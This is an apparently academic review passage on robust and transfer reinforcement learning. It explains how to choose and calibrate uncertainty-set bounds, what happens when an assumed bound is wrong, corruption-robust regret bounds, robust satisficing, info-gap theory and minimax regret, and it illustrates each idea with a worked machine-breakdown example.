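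Another version of the method measures distance by differences in value. Moving probability between two equally valuable states adds no distance, so the robot's drift into the next lane counts as zero. If the source and target differ by at most $\beta$ in this measure, the loss is at most $4\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$. The learner doesn't know the target's values and has to use the source's, which multiplies the bound by a mismatch factor. This factor is infinite if two states have the same value in the source but different worst-case values around the estimate.

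### Experiments with exact side information

Awad and colleagues tested the method on three grid tasks (Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi) and three control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum). They used between 1 and 10,000 target samples for each state and action, planned with radii of 0 and 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Two of the four baselines, Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration, learned only from target samples. The other two also used source data, and one received the true density ratios as weights.

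On CartPole, adding any of the kinds of side information tested gave better results than using target samples alone, even when both versions started from the source model. Element-by-element density ratios worked best and beat all the baselines. Awad and colleagues report similar trends on the other tasks.

The experiments also measured how much performance suffers when the ball stays centred on the source. In the source version of CartPole, each action leads to one randomly chosen state with a probability of about 10%, to another with a probability of about 40%, and otherwise to any of the remaining states. The target swaps these two probabilities, so the distance between source and target is about 0.30. A ball around the source therefore needs a radius of 0.40 to contain every model within 0.1 of the target. Policies planned with such balls performed poorly in the target.

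The experiments tested side information under favourable conditions. The distance and moment bounds equalled the true differences between source and target. The element-by-element bound was the true density ratio plus 1, so subtracting 1 and multiplying by the source probabilities would give the target model without any data. The experiments therefore show how much perfectly accurate bounds help, but not how well the method works with the rough bounds an engineer might have.

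The transitions aren't realistic either. CartPole keeps the usual states, but the pole jumps between randomly chosen positions instead of falling under gravity. In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the intended direction about 12% of the time in the source and 58% in the target, a difference that no change in friction would produce.

In a separate test, Awad and colleagues used a version of CartPole with softmax transitions that had four parameters, two of them shared with the source. Fixing the shared parameters consistently gave a smaller loss than ignoring them.

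### Where a bound can come from

Limits on physical quantities can justify a distance bound. Suppose the next state in both environments is $s'=f(s,a,\theta)+\xi$, where $\theta$ stands for physical parameters such as friction and mass, the noise $\xi$ has the same distribution in both, and $f$ is Lipschitz in $\theta$, meaning that a parameter change of size $\varepsilon$ moves the next state by at most $L\varepsilon$. If the environments' parameters differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then the same state, action and noise lead to next states within $L\varepsilon$ of each other, so the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions is at most $L\varepsilon$.

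For example, a skidding robot loses about $0.98\mu$ metres per second of speed in a tenth of a second, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If the simulator uses $\mu=0.60$ and the real floor's coefficient is between 0.55 and 0.65, the Wasserstein distance is at most $0.98\times0.05=0.049$ metres per second. A payload limit also gives a bound. A push of 10 newtons for a tenth of a second gives a 5-kilogram robot a speed of 0.20 metres per second, or 0.18 if it carries an extra half kilogram, so a payload of up to half a kilogram changes the next speed by at most 0.02 metres per second.

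If distinct states are at least $m$ apart, the total variation distance is at most $L\varepsilon/m$. The friction limit gives a bound of 0.49 when speeds are spaced 0.1 apart, but 4.9 when they are spaced 0.01 apart, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The conversion can also fail when a program rounds continuous speeds to a grid. Speeds of 0.23 and 0.26 differ by less than 0.049, but they round to 0.2 and 0.3. Without noise, the two rounded models then share no outcomes, so their total variation distance is 1.

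The Wasserstein bound avoids both problems if the planner uses it directly. If a state's value changes by at most 10 per metre per second, the friction limit lowers the average value of the next state by at most 0.49. The calculation still relies on the formula $f$, the noise and the friction limits being right. If the real robot has a loose wheel that the formula leaves out, the true distance can be larger than any value the calculation gives.

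Expert judgement can replace the calculation, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. An expert can judge a breakdown rate more easily than a total variation distance, so it makes sense to ask for the rate and convert it. If an engineer says that at most one fast step in ten ends in a breakdown, the bound is 0.08 around the source's 0.02. The method doesn't test this judgement, and a few uneventful trials are weak evidence for it, since a machine with a breakdown probability of 0.12, above the engineer's limit, still survives 20 fast steps 8% of the time.

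A learner with samples of the same action from both environments can also estimate the distance or density ratio between them directly. But an estimate is a bound only if it includes a margin for sampling error. If 20 target trials contain no breakdown, the estimated density ratio for breakdowns is zero, and using it as $B$ would rule breakdowns out. Samples of some states and actions also don't show how much the environments differ in the others.

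### How many target trials the owner needs

The owner of the machine can bound the breakdown probability in the target directly. Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for a frequency $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent trials. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose 30 of 1,000 fast steps in the target end in a breakdown. The limit is then $0.030+0.043=0.073$, just below the switching point of 0.074. Fast running guarantees 6.04 with 95% confidence, slightly more than the 6 from careful running, so the owner can switch. With the same breakdown rate in 400 trials, the limit is 0.098 and the owner still has to run the machine carefully.

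Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals for rare events because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has. Schnitzer and colleagues mention the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial probabilities and is much narrower here.

| Breakdowns in target trials | Hoeffding limit | Guaranteed value of fast running | Clopper–Pearson limit | Guaranteed value of fast running |
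|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 0.166 | 4.01 | 0.085 | 5.66 |
| 12 in 400 | 0.098 | 5.32 | 0.052 | 6.82 |
| 30 in 1,000 | 0.073 | 6.04 | 0.043 | 7.23 |

At a breakdown rate of 3%, the owner needs about 950 trials with Hoeffding's limit, but 200 are enough with Clopper–Pearson. Since every breakdown is permanent, the owner would lose about 28 machines using Hoeffding's limit and 6 using Clopper–Pearson.

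The bound from the source remains useful when there are few trials. With 3 breakdowns in 100, the Hoeffding limit of 0.166 is higher than the 0.12 the owner already knew, so the owner should keep 0.12. The owner also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If the owner checks the limit after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 0.074, a low value is more likely to occur by chance, and the confidence is less than 95%.

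### Calibrating the size and shape of a set

The machine has only one unknown probability, but when there are many possible next states, the shape of the set matters as well as its size. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) measure the distance of a distribution $q$ from the set's centre $\hat p$ with a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i|q_i-\hat p_i|$. Each weight is proportional to how far a state's estimated value lies from the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. Shifting probability to or from a very good or very bad state then counts as a larger distance, so the worst case within a given radius is less severe.

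Russel and colleagues recalculate the radius for each set of weights to keep the confidence level the same. They tested the method on RiverSwim, a standard learning problem, with 100 samples for each state and action. At 95% confidence, the weights raised the guaranteed return of Bayesian sets from 2,278 to 21,591. With sets based on Hoeffding's inequality, the same kind of weighting raised it only from 490 to 655.

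Several papers from 2026 study how to choose the centre and radius of the uncertainty set in distributionally robust optimisation, where a single decision has to do well under the worst probability distribution in the set. They don't deal with sequences of actions, in which errors accumulate.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the centre of the set can come from any predictive model, as long as the set contains the true distribution with the required probability. If the predicted centre is always at least as close to the truth as the observed frequencies are, the set never needs a larger radius than one centred on those frequencies. This can matter a lot when outcomes have many dimensions, because in the standard formula for a Wasserstein ball around the observed frequencies, halving the radius takes four times the data in two dimensions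 but 1,024 times in ten.

Guo sets the radius with split-conformal calibration, which measures the prediction error in held-out past cases and picks a radius large enough to cover the required share of them. The guarantee assumes that the next case resembles those cases, so a robot would need a record of earlier transfers to similar targets. In Guo's experiments, calibration could make the sets more reliable, but it didn't automatically shrink the radii or improve decisions.

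Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use held-out data to change the set's shape as well. If outcomes exceed the forecast's 95th percentile 20% of the time, the forecast gives too little probability to high values. Their method estimates such errors across the range of outcomes, then moves the set's centre and stretches it to correct them. In simulations and a study of power outages, this led to better decisions than standard Wasserstein sets. The radius still has to allow for error in the estimated correction. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with a vector of radii, also chosen from data.

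A learned radius can also become too small. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Guo trains a neural network to set the radius from current market conditions and tests it on a portfolio of 20 stocks. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with a fixed radius of 35.4, and the portfolio earned 26.3% a year with the learned radius and 27.5% with the fixed one. The learned radius covered only 75.5% of the forecast errors, below the 90% target. Guo attributes the shortfall to training that also rewarded small radii and profitable decisions, and suggests a conformal correction for users who need strict coverage.

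## When the assumed bound is wrong or missing

Trials in the target can break machines, and an owner who can't accept those losses has to assume a bound. The assumed bound can be too small or too large. In the following examples, fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.02 in the source, and careful running never breaks it. The bound limits how far the probability for fast running in the target can be from 0.02.

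In the earlier transfer example, an owner who assumes a bound of 0.10 when the target is identical to the source runs the machine carefully and earns 2.47 less than fast running would have. Suppose instead that the owner assumes a bound of 0.05, but fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.20 in the target. The robust value of fast running is 6.13, which is higher than the 6 from careful running, so the owner runs the machine fast and earns only 3.57.

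| Assumed bound | Policy | Guaranteed return | True breakdown probability | Actual return | Loss compared with the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Careful | 6 | 0.02 | 6 | 2.47 |
| 0.10 | Careful | 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Fast | 6.13 | 0.02 | 8.47 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Fast | 6.13 | 0.08 | 5.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | Fast | 6.13 | 0.20 | 3.57 | 2.43 |

A false bound isn't always harmful. If the assumed bound is 0.10 and the true probability is 0.20, the target lies outside the set, but the owner loses nothing because the return from careful running doesn't depend on how often fast running breaks the machine. A bound that is slightly too small also does little damage. If the assumed bound is 0.07 and the true probability is 0.08, the owner loses 0.19.

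This holds more generally. Suppose the target's total variation distance from the source is $\Gamma+e$ instead of the assumed $\Gamma$. Some mixture of the source and target models then lies inside the ball and within $e$ of the target. A policy's value under this mixture is at least its robust value, so by Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, its return in the target falls short of the guarantee by at most

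$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

With a discount of 0.9, an excess of 0.01 can lower the return by at most 0.83 below the guarantee, and an excess of 0.13 by at most 5.39. In the table, the actual shortfalls are 0.32 and 2.56. The owner can't calculate this correction without knowing $e$, though. Choosing the bound by looking at the guarantee is also dangerous, because a smaller bound always gives a guarantee at least as high, and a bound of zero would give one of 8.47.

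### One false bound among several sources

The maximum operator, which uses the most favourable source for each state and action, gives a valid lower bound only if the target is within the assumed distance of every source it might use. Suppose the owner has five sources, and running the machine fast breaks it with probability 0.02 in one and 0.11 in the other four. The owner assumes that the target is within 0.05 of each, but its true probability is 0.12, so the assumption is false for the source at 0.02.

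The operator picks the source at 0.02 because its worst probability, 0.07, gives the highest proxy, 6.13. The owner therefore runs the machine fast and earns 4.81. With any one of the other four sources alone, the worst probability would have been 0.16 and the proxy 4.10, and the owner would have correctly chosen to run the machine carefully.

If at most $m$ of the bounds are false, the owner can protect against this by using the $(m+1)$-th highest update. At least one of the $m+1$ highest updates comes from a source with a valid bound, so the lowest of them is still pessimistic. With $m=1$, the owner uses the second-highest update, gets a proxy of 4.10 and runs the machine carefully. This protection requires a limit on the number of false bounds, and it makes the proxy lower than necessary when all the bounds are true.

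Comparing the sources can sometimes show that an assumed bound is wrong. If the target is within $\Gamma$ of two sources, the sources can't be more than $2\Gamma$ apart. Sources at 0.02 and 0.20 would be 0.18 apart, so a common bound of 0.05 would have to be false for at least one of them. But the sources at 0.02 and 0.11 are only 0.09 apart, so they pass this test.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tests of negative transfer has a similar structure. In most of the sources, the can-collecting robot's searches succeed with a probability below 0.1, and waiting is best. In one added source, they succeed with probability 0.9, and searching is best. Zhang and colleagues report that the maximum operator avoids negative transfer, but if all the sources share a radius below 0.9, the operator uses the added source to evaluate searching. If the target's success probability is 0.1, as in their main experiment,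 the bound for the added source holds only with a radius of at least 0.8. With a radius of 0.5, the robot would plan as if searches succeeded with probability 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues concede that domain randomisation can outperform their method when the prior knowledge is inaccurate, but they are referring to a bound that is too large. They describe their main contribution as "robust performance across all scenarios", which is true only of scenarios that satisfy the bound. If the bound is too small, their method can be less cautious than domain randomisation. In the example with five sources, fast running has an average return of 5.72, so domain randomisation runs the machine carefully and earns 1.19 more than the maximum operator.

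### Why some restriction on the target is necessary

An owner who distrusts every bound might hope to find a policy that is safe without one. But if the target can have any transition probabilities, the highest return that a policy can guarantee from state $s$ is

$$\max_a r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{s'}\max_a r(s',a).$$

Having no bound is equivalent to having a total variation bound of 1. The worst-case transitions then move the agent to the least rewarding state after the first step and keep it there. For the machine, the guarantee is again 1. If a broken machine still earned 0.3 per step, the guarantee would be $1+9\times0.3=3.7$. This calculation uses only the rewards and the discount, so data about the source's transitions can't improve the guarantee.

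Careful running's guarantee of 6 is consistent with this, because it depends on the owner knowing that careful running never breaks the machine in the target. That requires outside knowledge, since a policy that is careful in the source may not be careful elsewhere. If careful running could break the machine with probability 0.12, the guarantee would fall to 2.88, and it would fall to 0.6 if the machine could break at the first step.

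Without such knowledge, the owner can't guarantee a small loss relative to the best policy either. Suppose there are two possible targets. In target A, fast running breaks the machine immediately and careful running never does. Target B reverses these effects. The source data are the same whichever target is real, so the owner must choose one policy for both. Let $x$ be the probability that this policy starts with a fast step. In A, it loses at least $5x$ on average, because the best return is 6 and a fast step earns only 1 before the machine breaks. In B, it loses at least $9.4(1-x)$ on average, because the best return is 10 and a careful first step earns only 0.6. Whatever $x$ is, at least one of these losses is 3.26 or more. Memory doesn't help, because a wrong first step breaks the machine permanently.

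But the restriction doesn't have to cover the whole environment. An owner who knows that careful running is safe, but knows nothing about fast running, can still guarantee 6. For a robot, it might be enough to know that stopping is safe everywhere, even if the engineers don't know how its motors behave at full speed. A guarantee requires knowledge about the actions its policy uses, and outside knowledge about a few conservative actions may be easier to justify than a bound for every state and action.

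### Known and unknown amounts of corruption

Researchers have studied more precisely how much knowing a bound helps in a related problem, where an adversary corrupts part of an agent's training. The agent plays $T$ episodes in a fixed environment, except that in some episodes the adversary changes the rewards or transition probabilities. For example, someone might put misleading traffic signs along a self-driving car's route. If $c_t$ measures the change in episode $t$, the total corruption is $C=\sum_t c_t$. Regret is the total return the agent loses compared with the best policy for the uncorrupted environment.

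Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, give the agent an assumed limit $\bar C$. Their algorithm fits value estimates to the data by regression, and it gives less weight to observations of unfamiliar situations, where the agent has little other data to contradict a false observation. A higher assumed limit reduces these weights further. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, they prove that

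$$\text{regret}\lesssim\begin{cases}\sqrt T+\bar C & \text{if } C\le\bar C,\\ T & \text{if } C>\bar C.\end{cases}$$

With 10,000 episodes and a corruption limit of 500, the regret bound is about 600 as long as corruption stays within the limit. At 501 the bound jumps to 10,000, which is no better than the bound for an agent that learns nothing, since the return in each episode is at most 1. The actual regret may rise more gradually, but the theorem gives no intermediate guarantee.

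Overestimating the corruption also worsens the bound, which depends on the assumed limit and not on the actual amount. But a limit of about $\sqrt T$, which is 100 in this example, doesn't change the order of the bound, because the agent already loses about that much to ordinary sampling error. Similarly, if the nominal model is right, the machine's owner loses nothing by assuming any radius below the switching radius of 0.054.

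Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use the limit to enlarge confidence intervals. If the agent has observed a transition with frequency $\hat p$ in $m$ visits to a state-action pair, the interval extends in each direction by

$$16\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,\ell}{m}}+\frac{64\,(C+\ell)}{m},$$

where $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor. A corruption of 5 adds 0.32 after 1,000 visits but only 0.032 after 10,000. The interval shrinks because the total corruption is fixed, so uncorrupted data gradually outweigh it.

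A simulator that is wrong in the same way in every episode doesn't meet this condition. If each episode adds 0.1 to the total corruption, the total is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and 10,000 after 100,000, so more data never outweigh the error. Ye and colleagues treat this persistent error as a special case of corruption, and in that case their bound on the regret per episode stops falling at a level proportional to the error. The guarantee in transfer similarly depends on $\Gamma$ even with unlimited source data.

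### How an agent can learn the limit from feedback

When the agent doesn't know how much corruption to expect, a single guess is "risky either way", as Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, put it. Their solution is to try several guesses at once:

1. Start several copies of a robust algorithm. Each copy assumes a limit twice as high as the one before.
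2. Before each episode, pick one copy at random to choose the policy, with higher probabilities for copies that assume lower limits.
3. Compare the rewards that the copies have earned, adjusting for how often each was used. Allow for chance and for the regret that each copy should have if its limit is correct.
4. If a copy has earned clearly less than one with a higher limit, discard the lowest limit and start again with the others.

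With high probability, step 4 never discards a limit that is at least as high as the actual corruption.

The probabilities in step 2 keep the more cautious copies from losing too much reward. Suppose the copies assume that total corruption is at most 128, 256, 512 and so on. The agent uses the first copy in about half of the episodes, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. If the total corruption is 512, the third copy encounters only about 64 of it, so it needs to allow for little more than that. The first two copies also need to allow for only about 64 if their limits are correct. All the copies therefore lose similar amounts of reward, although they assume very different totals.

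For environments with a limited number of states and actions, Wei and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt T+C$ over $T$ episodes is achievable without knowing the amount of corruption $C$. This is the best possible order. Some earlier methods for unknown corruption had bounds of order $\sqrt T+C^2$. With 10,000 episodes and a corruption of 200, $\sqrt T+C$ is 300, while $\sqrt T+C^2$ is 40,100, which exceeds the number of episodes and is therefore uninformative.

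Ye and colleagues' method for adapting to an unknown $C$ still requires a limit on the corruption in any single episode, and the adversary has to commit to its changes before it sees the agent's action. They also study a stronger adversary that acts afterwards. Their method doesn't apply to that adversary, so they return to a fixed limit.

Jin and colleagues extend the approach to rewards that can change arbitrarily in every episode, while $C$ counts only changes in the transitions. When $C$ is unknown, another algorithm runs copies with different guesses of $C$ and gradually favours the ones that do well. For easier problems, where the best actions are clearly better than the others, they prove a much lower regret, but only for an agent that knows $C$. In their basic bound for known $C$, each unit of corruption can add on the order of $LS^4A$ to the regret, where $S$ is the number of states,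 $A$ the number of actions and $L$ the number of steps per episode. With ten states, two actions and five steps, that is roughly 100,000.

Feedback isn't enough if the transitions can change without limit. Jin and colleagues cite a proof by Tian and coauthors that any algorithm's regret over $T$ episodes of $L$ steps each can then be of order $\min(T,\sqrt{2^L T})$. If $L$ is 20, $2^L$ is about a million, so for roughly the first million episodes the agent may do no better than one that learns nothing.

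All these methods rely on the agent getting most of its experience in the environment where its performance counts, so that a bound that is too low eventually leads to low rewards. Suppose the machine's owner compares policies planned with bounds of 0.05 and 0.10. If the true breakdown probability is 0.20, the policies earn 3.57 and 6 in the target, and the owner would correctly choose the larger bound. But if the owner runs the same comparison in the source, the policies earn 8.47 and 6, and the owner would choose the smaller bound, however high the breakdown probability in the target.

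In zero-shot transfer, the learner has no target data before deployment, so only the source comparison is possible. More source episodes make its result more certain, but they don't show how the target behaves. Even a little target feedback can make it possible to test the bound. Suppose the owner runs five machines fast for ten steps each in the target and rejects the smaller bound if at least three break. The owner would reject it 99% of the time if the breakdown probability per step is 0.20, and only 5% of the time if it is 0.02. In the more dangerous target, the test would usually destroy four or five machines, and it may not be feasible at all for a robot that can't be replaced.

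### Choosing a required return instead of a radius

Some objectives don't ask the designer for a radius. Robust satisficing starts with a required return $\tau$ and looks for the policy that can meet it under the largest deviation from the nominal model. If $\mathcal U(\rho)$ is the set of radius $\rho$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \max\big\{\rho:\ V^\pi_{\mathcal U(\rho)}\ge\tau\big\}.$$

Suppose careful running, which has a nominal breakdown probability of zero, is slightly uncertain too. A deviation of $\rho$ can raise the machine's breakdown probability by $\rho$ for fast running and by $\rho/10$ for careful running.

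| Required return | Deviation that fast running tolerates | Deviation that careful running tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.028 | Misses the requirement even with no deviation | Fast |
| 5.9 | 0.057 | 0.019 | Fast |
| 5.67 | 0.065 | 0.065 | Tie |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.222 | Careful |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.556 | Careful |

Calculating the largest deviation a policy tolerates is useful when a contract or safety rule specifies the required return. The result is also easy to discuss with an engineer, who can consider whether a deviation of 0.222 is plausible, which the calculation can't determine. If the actual deviation is larger than the policy tolerates, the required return is no longer guaranteed.

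The designer still has to choose the centre and shape of the sets. The table assumes that careful running is a tenth as uncertain as fast running. If the ratio were a half, careful running would tolerate a deviation of only 0.044 at a required return of 5, and the owner would choose fast running. The choice of policy can also change abruptly with the required return (here at 5.67), as it does with the radius in ordinary robust planning.

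Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory applies the same idea to decisions under severe uncertainty. Engineers have used it for structures that face earthquakes, and conservation biologists have used it for endangered parrots. Its supporters argue that people with limited knowledge should often seek an adequate result that survives large errors rather than the best result for an unreliable estimate.

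Moshe Sniedovich, the best-known critic of info-gap decision theory, objects that its analysis is local. It starts from an estimate and expands outwards until a decision fails, so it can ignore most of the possibilities if the estimate is poor. He considers it unsuitable for the severe uncertainty it is supposed to handle. Defenders reply that the estimate is the best one available, and that it is useful to know how wrong that estimate can be before a decision fails.

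Both points partly hold for transfer. The tolerated deviation is correct for the model, whatever the target is. But ranking policies by it makes sense only if targets close to the source are more plausible than distant ones. If the source is a poor guide, a policy that tolerates 0.091 in one direction may be safer than one that tolerates 0.222 in another. An ordinary uncertainty set around the source has the same weakness, although its bound at least sets an explicit limit on how far away the target can be.

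Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a form of Wald's maximin rule. Ben-Haim disagrees because his method looks for an acceptable outcome rather than optimising the worst case over all possibilities. The dispute makes little practical difference to the machine, because both approaches use the same robust values. They differ in whether the designer fixes the radius and maximises the return or fixes the return and maximises the radius.

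Bayesians make the more general criticism that one can reproduce any sensible rule of this kind by assigning probabilities to the possible environments and maximising the expected return. Suppose the owner is again certain that careful running is safe and thinks that the breakdown probability for fast running is either 0.02 or 0.20. Fast running then has the higher expected return if the owner assigns 0.02 a probability above about 49.5%. The owner no longer has to choose a radius, but an owner with no basis for a bound may have no basis for that probability either.

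### Minimising regret

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best policy for each possible environment and minimises the largest difference:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V_P^{\pi'}-V_P^\pi\Big].$$

Here regret means the loss from deploying one fixed policy, without learning. With a bound of 0.10, the regret can reach 4 for careful running but only 1.19 for fast running, as the comparison with domain randomisation showed. Minimax regret therefore selects fast running, whereas the ordinary robust objective selects careful running. The owner accepts a drop in guaranteed return from 6 to 4.81 to avoid missing a gain of up to 4.

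Minimax regret can lead to a reasonable choice even with no limit on the breakdown probability for fast running. Careful running can still lose at most 4, while fast running can lose 5, so the owner runs the machine carefully. If the owner can choose a speed at random before starting and then keep to it, the best choice is to run fast with probability 4/9, which limits the expected loss to 2.22. But these results depend on knowing that careful running is safe. For targets A and B, where either speed could be the dangerous one, no policy could guarantee an expected loss below 3.26.

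Minimax regret also depends on the best case. If the possible breakdown probabilities are 0.02 and 0.20, the largest losses are 2.43 for fast running and 2.47 for careful running, so the owner runs the machine fast. Replacing 0.02 with 0.03 lowers the largest loss from careful running to 1.87, so the owner runs it carefully instead. The ordinary robust objective depends only on the unfavourable end of the range. With minimax regret, an overly optimistic model can make the policy too risky, so the designer has to justify both ends.

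Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a setting in which the uncertainty is resolved shortly before deployment. For example, a disaster-rescue team may have to train before it knows which roads are blocked, but it can inspect the area before it starts. It can't practise a separate plan for every possible map, so it prepares $k$ plans and then chooses the best one for the actual map. With a finite list of environments $\mathcal M$, the problem is

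$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \min_{i}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V_M^{\pi'}-V_M^{\pi_i}\Big].$$

This problem is provably NP-hard even for a single policy. KAPS, an exact algorithm, searches for a way to divide the environments into $k$ groups and for the best policy for each group. It can rule out many divisions early, because adding an environment to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret. If two environments conflict too much to share a policy, KAPS can discard every division that puts them together.

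In their experiments, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. The machine example shows how this can happen. An owner who prepares both a fast and a careful policy has no regret if they choose correctly between them. The owner only needs to know whether the breakdown probability is above or below 0.074, and choosing wrongly when it is close to that value causes little regret.

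Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, because a policy with memory could identify its environment and act as several policies in one. Their method therefore needs a source of information outside the policy, such as the rescue team's inspection. It also needs a list that includes the real environment. If the list contains breakdown probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 but the true probability is 0.20, KAPS finds that a single policy, running the machine fast, has no regret on the list. Preparing more policies wouldn't add one that runs the machine carefully, because no environment on the list requires it.
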